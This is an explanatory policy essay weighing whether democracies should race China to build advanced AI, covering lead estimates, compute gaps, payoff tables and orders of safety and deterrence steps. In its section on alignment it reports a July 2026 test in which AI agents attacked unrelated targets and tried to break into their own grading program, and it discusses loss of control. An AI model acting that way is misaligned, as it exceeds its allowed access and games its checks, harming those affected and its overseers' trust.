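# Should democracies race to build advanced AI? Speed, safety and the order of policy steps

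## What is being decided, and what do the terms mean?

Companies in the United States and China are far ahead of the rest of the world in building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the American companies lead the Chinese ones by some months. People disagree about what a democracy should do with such a lead. Some think liberal democracies must build advanced AI before authoritarian rivals, above all China, and can then make it safe from a position of strength. Others think speed itself raises the risk of losing control of the technology, so safety measures or an agreement between states must come first.

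A government whose companies are ahead in AI must decide whether to push them to speed up, let them hold their pace, or make them slow down. It has to choose without knowing what its rival will do or how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems behave as people intend. Speeding up would be a needless risk if the rival would have held back and the technical problem is hard. Slowing down would needlessly give up an advantage if the rival rushes on and the problem is easy.

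US President Donald Trump opposes calls to slow down AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. Yet in the same passage he says that developers must slow down. Both men want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about how much of its lead it can give up for the sake of caution.

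### Advanced AI, alignment and loss of control

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions differ slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it by performance on "most" cognitive tasks, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) by performance on all of them. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so the term may refer to much less capable AI in a government document than in a research paper.

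Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a failure from July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The economic damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

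Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a bad actor tells it to do. Much of the disagreement about racing comes from how people weigh these two dangers. People who mainly fear misuse by a dictatorship care most about who builds advanced AI first. That matters less to people who mainly fear loss of control, because they think an uncontrolled system would also harm the country that built it.

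### Lead, race and safety cost

A lead is how far one side's best systems are ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei recently said that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises questions that a number of months can't answer. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of leading, partly agrees. It treats the models themselves as the most important of four fronts, alongside adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

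A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter test, under which a state races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors' developers. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no race without such a finish line, just as there is no GDP race. They take the finish line to be a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning superiority great enough to dominate every other state.

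Safety cost is the speed, money or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, Anthropic recently delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate in money that looks much smaller, the writer Scott Alexander's figure of at most 1–2% of training costs for safety regulation. The two figures don't really conflict, since the first covers a decision to wait and the second covers rules that developers can follow while they keep working. Anyone who calls the safety cost small or ruinous should therefore specify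 which kind they mean.

### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state takes steps for its own safety, another feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off, even if neither meant any harm. Rendall and colleagues expect advanced AI to create a severe security dilemma. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, which makes a rival's progress frightening even when its intentions are modest. Governments also can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so two of them may look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

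Even a proposal to slow down can look like a threat. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut it out of global AI governance. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei's plan combines talks with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy.

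Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the logic of racing, as its supporters see it, in a table of payoffs for two states. Racing alone is worth 4 to the state that does it, restraint by both is worth 3 to each, a race by both is worth 2 to each, and restraint alone is worth 0. Only the ranking of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they held back, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

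The advice depends on how the outcomes are ranked. If racing alone carries so much danger of losing control that it is worse than restraint by both, a state does best to race when its rival races and hold back when its rival holds back, so its choice depends on what it believes about its rival. If a race by both is likely enough to end in catastrophe that even holding back alone would be better, a state should not race even against a rival that does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the supporters' ranking, though they grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. They don't think China is certain to, while Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. These two judgements are compatible, because a government can want to lead in AI without committing everything to being first to AGI.

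### Four orders of steps

Most of the proposals draw on the same stock of measures: build, make safe, restrain the rival, negotiate. They put them in different orders.

Anthropic's *2028* wants the lead first. The United States and its allies would tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation, and so secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That margin would then pay for safety, because companies with a rival at their heels feel pressure to skip tests, and Anthropic thinks talks with Beijing go best from far ahead. (Anthropic is a contestant here, and would gain if its Chinese competitors fell back.)

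Scott Alexander supports adopting safety measures now and accepting whatever delay they bring. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argues that their effect on the race is "too small to matter" and might even help the American side.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would start with an agreement. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, not a forecast, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the scenario, describe a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, followed by a decade of cautious work on alignment.

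The last order starts with holding the rival back, through chip controls or threats, while safety catches up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centres. This threat would restrain an American sprint as much as a Chinese one.

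These orders are easy to combine. Hendrycks and colleagues pair competitiveness with deterrence, and Anthropic's route to a lead relies heavily on chip controls. Alongside chip controls, Amodei's September plan calls for outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic has committed to on its own, then common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He adds that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

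The order still matters, because an early step can undermine a later one. If a government first builds an overwhelming lead, its rival may no longer believe any offer of restraint. But the lead may shrink if the government negotiates first and the talks drag on.

People also differ on how much to slow development, whichever step they would take first. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which companies build systems above a given capability, without necessarily stopping. A moratorium halts development above a given capability until stated conditions are met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one under a coalition led by the United States and China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, as reported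 in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*. It also matters whether a pause binds one side or everyone. The commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building advanced AI first is a reason against a pause by one side, and asks him to say whether he would want one that bound everyone.

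### Who is racing whom

"Democracies" is too broad a term for the leading side, which consists of private firms in one country. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* places companies in the United States and China far ahead of all others at the frontier of AI. The American firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the US government can regulate them, help them or leave them alone. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, which work under the jurisdiction of a one-party state.

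Some other democracies can affect the pace, though they don't set it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that are essential to making the most advanced chips, so American chip controls work much better with their help. Others contribute research or try to write rules. So far the rules have had little substance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain as a case where great-power rivalry reduced ambitious proposals to minimal pledges, such as a promise to meet again.

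Companies are competing with each other to build advanced AI, and so are countries. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes a collective action problem at two levels, in which companies can't slow down because of other companies and countries can't because of other countries. The logic is similar at both levels, but the remedies differ because Congress could bind every American developer with one law, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors; states also fear attack. Some formal models combine the two kinds of competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one from 2022 that joins the security dilemma of nuclear arms races to features of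 patent races.

People often use evidence about the rivalry between American companies to settle questions about the rivalry between America and China, or the reverse. Anthropic's six-week delay shows why this is a mistake. The delay is a large part of a gap of a few months between American companies, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a national lead of six to 12 months. It may not reduce the national lead at all. If Anthropic waits and Google does not, America's best system is Google's, and China is no closer than before. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A law that delayed every American company by six weeks would not put any of them behind its American competitors, but it would shorten the national lead by the full six weeks.

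Anthropic says that a close Chinese pursuer pushes American companies to release models before testing them properly. On Amodei's own figures, though, the American companies' closest pursuers are each other. This complicates the plan to lead first, because a bigger lead over China would not reduce the pressure to release early unless somebody also dealt with the rivalry between American companies.

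### Four facts on which the choice turns

How long a government can delay for safety depends on the size of its lead. With a one-year lead, it can delay several months and still be ahead, but with a lead of a few weeks, it risks losing that lead by adopting almost any safety measure that takes time.

How much the size of a lead matters depends on the value of being first. Coming second by a month would be a disaster if the first state to build advanced AI could dominate all the others, but it would be a familiar setback if rivals could soon copy the breakthrough or if its benefits depended on factories and years of adoption.

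But speed also adds risk. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn to align strong systems by working with them, in which case waiting helps less than it seems to.

The last fact is whether verification is possible, meaning whether one state can check that another is holding back. If it is, two rivals can slow down together and keep their relative positions; otherwise, each has to plan for the other to cheat. The best choice also depends on how the four facts combine. A large lead and a high risk from speed make slowing down alone look sensible, while a small lead and a high value of being first make a checkable agreement very useful. The hardest case is a small lead, a high value of being first, a high risk from speed and no way to check. The leader then can't safely race or wait, and changing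 the order of policy steps won't help much unless one of those facts changes first.

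## How far ahead are democracies, and would finishing first settle anything?

Most estimates from 2026 put American models four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, but they measure different things. The size of the lead should still be the easiest of these facts to establish, since anyone can give both countries' models the same test.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and late May 2026. It combined the scores from many tests into one index of capability. For each day in that period, it then looked for the last date on which the best closed model was no better than that day's best open one. The standard for "no better" was lenient, since the open model only had to beat the closed one in 5% of random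 resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with America. The two comparisons give similar answers as long as Chinese companies release their best models openly, which most of them do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic, which estimated in May that America led by "at least several months", thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private. If so, open models will become a worse measure of China's progress. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their strongest systems.

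The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model on a mathematics competition (97% against 100%) but fell far short on an unpublished programming test (44% against 78%). CAISI is part of a rival government, but it fixed its set of tests before it saw any results. *How far behind are open models*, an independent comparison, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two.

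The measured lead also depends on where the count starts. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on Epoch AI's index in November. A Chinese model released in late April 2026 that exactly matched GPT-5 would be more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release, but about five months behind if we count from the day Gemini 3 Pro passed it. The second count is closer to Epoch AI's method.

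In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched an American model four months older on short tasks that each test one skill, and one nearly seven months older on simulated attacks against a whole company network. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

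That same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which convinced some people that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

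The British and American testing bodies' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) tested K3 on hacking. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tries, K3 never wrote an exploit that ran the attacker's own code, while the leading models succeeded about 20 times. Both sets of results may be right, since K3 can be excellent at building websites and well behind at hacking. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He added that "the months are denser now", because models improve more in each month than they used to.

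Later estimates are mostly a little higher than Epoch AI's four months. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the lead at about four to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that open models trail by six to seven months on hacking. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to nine months. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours gave about six and a half. The lead in released models therefore seems to be roughly half a year, but the estimates' methods differ too much to show a trend.

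Headlines that give the gap as a percentage are less useful, because the figure depends on how hard the tests are. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) repeated a June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Yet Ahmed cites scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put the best Chinese model 28% below the best American one, at 47 points to 65. When both models can answer nearly every question, their scores are almost the same, even if the Chinese model reached that level eight months later.

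### The gaps in compute and adoption

The American advantage is much larger in compute, the computing power that companies need to train AI models and run them for users. Anthropic cites an analysis of the production plans of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, and Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

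Those are projections of output, so they don't show how much compute each country's AI developers have. Chinese companies also use American chips, some of them smuggled and some in data centres abroad, while American companies have chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Anthropic cites a study that puts the advantage at roughly 11 times if the US tightens its restrictions. The figure for tighter restrictions should be the higher of the two, so the estimates probably cover different chips or different years, and neither is precise.

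A country with so little compute can be only half a year behind partly because each further step in capability takes many times more compute, so ten times the compute yields much less than ten times the capability. The follower can also copy what the leader has already shown to work. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute (Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative).

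A compute advantage also matters once the models exist. If both countries had the same model, the one with 16 times the compute could run about 16 times as many copies, which might let it serve more customers or put more AI systems to work on research.

Adoption may not follow capability or compute, because a factory or a ministry doesn't always need the best model. AISI ran its simulated network attack for about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far. Many users would accept a model six months behind at such prices. So China could lead in everyday use while trailing in capability and compute.

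China doesn't seem to have caught up in AI adoption yet. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use free models, but Anthropic also says that businesses have adopted Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones.

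### Is China racing for the same thing?

There is good evidence that China wants to be strong in AI. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars in state funding for AI and chips, and to military planners who hope AI will help China match and then surpass the American armed forces. In the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks says China has "already rejected" slowing down the most advanced AI.

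None of this shows that China is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. The Associated Press describes American companies as pursuing the most advanced AI with huge amounts of compute, while China tries to get cheaper, open models widely adopted around the world. Even Anthropic says Beijing's AI+ Initiative and its interest in "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines) give high priority to using AI in the economy and the state.

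This evidence is hard to interpret because a country short of chips would behave in much the same way whatever it wanted. It would build efficient models because it lacked the chips for wasteful ones, and it might give them away because it couldn't attract customers by offering the best product. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have said they fear falling further behind for lack of compute, which suggests that the companies, at least, would like to reach the frontier. Beijing's use of plentiful chips would be better evidence of its aims. It could put them into ever larger training runs, or spread them across offices, hospitals and factories.

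China's aims could also change. According to the Associated Press, the head of its Ministry of State Security warned in September that hostile users could turn Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against China's critical infrastructure. A government that sees American models as weapons has a reason to want equally strong ones, even if its first aim was cheap adoption. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that believing in a race can create one by setting off a security dilemma.

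There is currently much stronger evidence that China wants capable AI in wide use than that it is pushing all-out for superintelligence. This makes China less likely to respond to American caution by racing to build it, though Chinese companies could still follow close behind.

### How a few months could become decisive

The case for finishing first rests on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. That advantage depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. The leader's systems would speed up its research, which would produce better systems that sped it up further. The follower would start the same process months later, and by then the leader could be far ahead. The leader would then have to turn that gap into military or economic power that nobody could resist, and use it before the follower caught up.

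A little arithmetic shows why the months could matter so much. Suppose both sides follow the same path and the follower is L months behind. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the gap is C(t) − C(t − L). When capability rises by the same amount every month, this gap never changes. But when capability doubles every d months, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, that means:

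| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The follower is six months behind on the calendar in every row. (Capability has to mean something countable here, such as the amount of research done in a month. Nobody knows how to convert that into military power.)

Anthropic also expects the lead to grow. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, and as AI systems do more of the research, they will help build their own successors. The 16-fold advantage could matter most here, because a follower that stole the leader's best model would still be able to run far fewer copies of it as researchers.

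Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would stay exponential. They argue that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that AI progress will run into limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. If capability levels off, the follower reaches nearly the same level a few months later and the gap closes. The leader would still be ahead for those few months, so it matters whether it could do anything permanent in that time.

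Arbel and Tokson think finishing first could settle the race only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research or threatened it with annihilation. Many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. This objection is better than the one about diminishing returns because it holds even if AI progress is very fast. It isn't conclusive, since Arbel and Tokson accept that a superintelligent system might have abilities that people could neither imagine nor counter.

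Doubts about domination also weaken the case for racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table. The table ranks racing alone above restraint by both, which makes sense if the winner can dominate everyone else. If it can't, winning is worth less but the danger of losing control remains. Restraint by both may then be the better outcome, in which case the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

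### Do leads in AI last?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Competitors had learned from o1 that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort.

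Some technologies have stayed with their inventors for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite as examples stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. They say those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

This argument is convincing about models but less so about the chips that run them. According to Anthropic, China has no access to extreme ultraviolet machines and can't make enough advanced chips without them. So a large part of the American lead in AI rests on one of the argument's own counterexamples. The argument partly allows for this, since it includes the claim that a lasting lead may come from chips, data centres and power.

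The o1 example also depends on a public release. A company that used its best system only for its own research would reveal much less to rivals. But rivals could still steal the system, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to stop a hostile state from doing so. China might then get superhuman systems right after the US did.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay written before GPT-5 existed, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander compares AI to stealth bombers, where a country that is behind still has planes, but slightly worse ones.

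Alexander allows one exception. If AI systems could improve themselves so fast that a country with a slight lead gained centuries of technology overnight, being first would settle everything, but nobody would have had time to check whether the systems still did what their makers wanted. He therefore objects to people who dismiss alignment because AI is a normal technology and then say that safety measures would lose the race. Losing would be a disaster only if AI isn't normal, and in that case alignment is the main problem.

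This is a strong reply to people who hold both views, but AI progress could fall somewhere between overnight change and normal technology. In one AI Futures Project example, AI takes 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to beating the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A leader with a six-month head start would be a third of the way through before the follower began. It would have some time to test its systems, and it might still gain a large advantage. We can't tell from Alexander's argument what to do in that case.

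### What a month of lead is worth

The answer depends on the type of race. In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear finish line. Only the final order matters, and the result is permanent. An indefinite race has no finish line, so positions matter throughout, but either side can reverse a loss. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and better armed than any rival, and Germany responded by building similar ships.

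In a definite race, winning by a day is as good as winning by a year. A leader that was six months ahead and knew exactly how fast its rival was moving could spend five months on safety and still win. In practice it doesn't know its rival's speed, so each month it spends on safety raises its chance of losing. The expected loss from a month's delay is that added chance multiplied by the whole value of winning, so a rise of 2 percentage points would mean an expected loss of 2% of that value. The loss might be close to zero when the lead is long, and large when the two sides are close to the finish and to each other.

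In an indefinite race, losing a month weakens the leader's position somewhat for a while, but the leader can make up the time later. The temporary loss may matter little in peacetime but could matter a lot in a war, and Alexander agrees that an AI lead might decide a badly timed war.

Prasad and Welch think the AI race will continue indefinitely and conclude that the US must stay ahead throughout. If China briefly caught up, they argue, Xi Jinping might decide to move against Taiwan before the opportunity passed. This is a good argument against falling behind, but a much weaker one against letting a lead shrink. If the US went from six months ahead to three, it would still be ahead. The argument also depends on leaders being able to tell which advantage would decide a war. The article's editor notes that navies invested too little in submarines before the First World War, and that the importance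 of aircraft carriers in the Second surprised many.

Prasad and Welch also fear that if China built economically transformative AI first, its economy could keep pulling further ahead of America's. That lead would be hard to reverse, which is more typical of a definite race than an indefinite one. A competition can start as one type and become the other, so people can agree that AI has no finish line today and still disagree about how much a month's lead will matter in 2028.

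In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Their uncertainty is understandable if they imagine a definite race with a hidden finish line, because no lead would ever feel safe. Sacks seems to have that kind of race in mind. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". In an indefinite race, which has no finish line, a government could decide how much of a lead it needs to avoid falling behind and use the rest of its lead to work on safety.

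## Why might a democracy want to lead, and could racing defeat that aim?

How big a lead a government needs depends on why it wants one. People who want democracies to lead give five main reasons. Advanced AI could let dictatorships rule without human enforcers, it could shift military power, and whoever leads could shape the rules for everyone else. A wide lead could also leave time for caution, and a leader could negotiate from a stronger position. A person can accept some of these reasons without the others, and they don't all call for the same policy.

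Two essays from 2024 made the argument prominent. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI for "robust military superiority" and share its benefits with countries that joined. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote both passages in *The Manhattan Trap* as part of the case they want to refute. They also saw the idea gaining influence in Washington, where in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

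The fullest recent statement of the case is the *2028* paper that Anthropic published in May 2026. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, because governments have cracked down on chip smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and on the copying of American models. In the other, governments did none of this and Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly as they are now.

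Every measure Anthropic recommends would also help it commercially, which is a reason to check its claims about its Chinese competitors against other sources.

### What each reason supports

Authoritarian rulers need people to carry out surveillance, censorship and punishment, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit and automate repression on a far greater scale. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications.

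It is less clear that an American lead would help. A government that wants to read all its citizens' messages needs only a good enough model, not the world's best. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, China matches that year's American models by 2029 or 2030, so the lead would spare people in Xinjiang this surveillance for a year or two at most. Anthropic also says that China has exported surveillance technology to other autocrats, and it hopes American systems will win most of the world market. But in the same scenario, Chinese companies keep their customers in "a narrow group of autocracies", the governments most likely to want such tools.

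In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" in its data centres, which could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is much longer than any estimate of today's gap, and longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for, so we can't infer from the comparison how much a six-month lead would help in a war.

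Hacking is a better example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. This is the most convincing of the military arguments because it doesn't depend on either side winning permanently. Defenders can repair a lot of software in a few months, and the repairs remain useful after the follower catches up.

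Some evidence suggests that whoever builds the models shapes the rules, but the builder doesn't have to be ahead. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Some foreign companies that used a DeepSeek model tried to remove its political bias, sometimes without success, and others didn't try. So a country that builds on another country's model can import that country's rules without choosing to. Yet Alibaba and DeepSeek were behind the American frontier when this happened, and their models probably spread because people could download and adapt them cheaply. A democracy that wants to shape the rules should therefore care about the price and availability of its models at least as much as about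 being a year ahead.

A wide lead makes AI development safer only if somebody uses the extra time for caution. Anthropic recommends only tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American exports. These measures all build or protect the lead, but none requires a company to use any of that time for safety.

Amodei's June essay partly fills this gap. He wants a law requiring outside testing of the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under this law, the government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. At least part of a lead would then become time for testing, which rivalry among American companies would otherwise probably use up.

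Anthropic also expects talks with China to go best when China is far behind, because America would then have more leverage. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai named export controls and the US Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it, as China's main grievance. They said removing organisations from the list would require little of Washington but be highly symbolic for Beijing. The United States therefore has things that China wants. But the most valuable of these, advanced chips, would be hard to trade, because selling them in return for restraint would shrink the lead that made the bargain possible.

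### Would a democratic winner be safer?

The case for leading also assumes that American companies would handle advanced AI more safely than Chinese ones. People often judge this by how many companies publish the results of safety tests. Anthropic says that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any by 2025, and that none had published results from tests on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

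Counting models instead of companies gives a much lower figure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. It counted specific findings about a named model, such as its harmful outputs or its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), but not general claims that a company had tested a model.

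SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). This greatly lowers the percentage. If each of the nine companies had published results for one model, the figure would be 100% when counting companies but about 1% when counting models.

SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages and gave no comparable figure for American companies. A missing result also doesn't show that nobody ran a test. The newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT, a state-backed research academy, has launched safety assessments for 2026 and invited Chinese companies to register.

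The study's percentage is less informative than its finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

Part of the difference lies in what people in China mean by AI safety. Asia Society found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat it as compliance, while regulators focus on keeping politically sensitive material out of model outputs. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about the common belief among Western researchers that Chinese views on it were converging with their own.

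Chinese institutions study extreme AI risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published tests of Chinese and foreign models for such risks in 2025, using software from the UK AI Security Institute. But *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. AI Frontiers also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them by 2025, though compliance elsewhere was uneven too.

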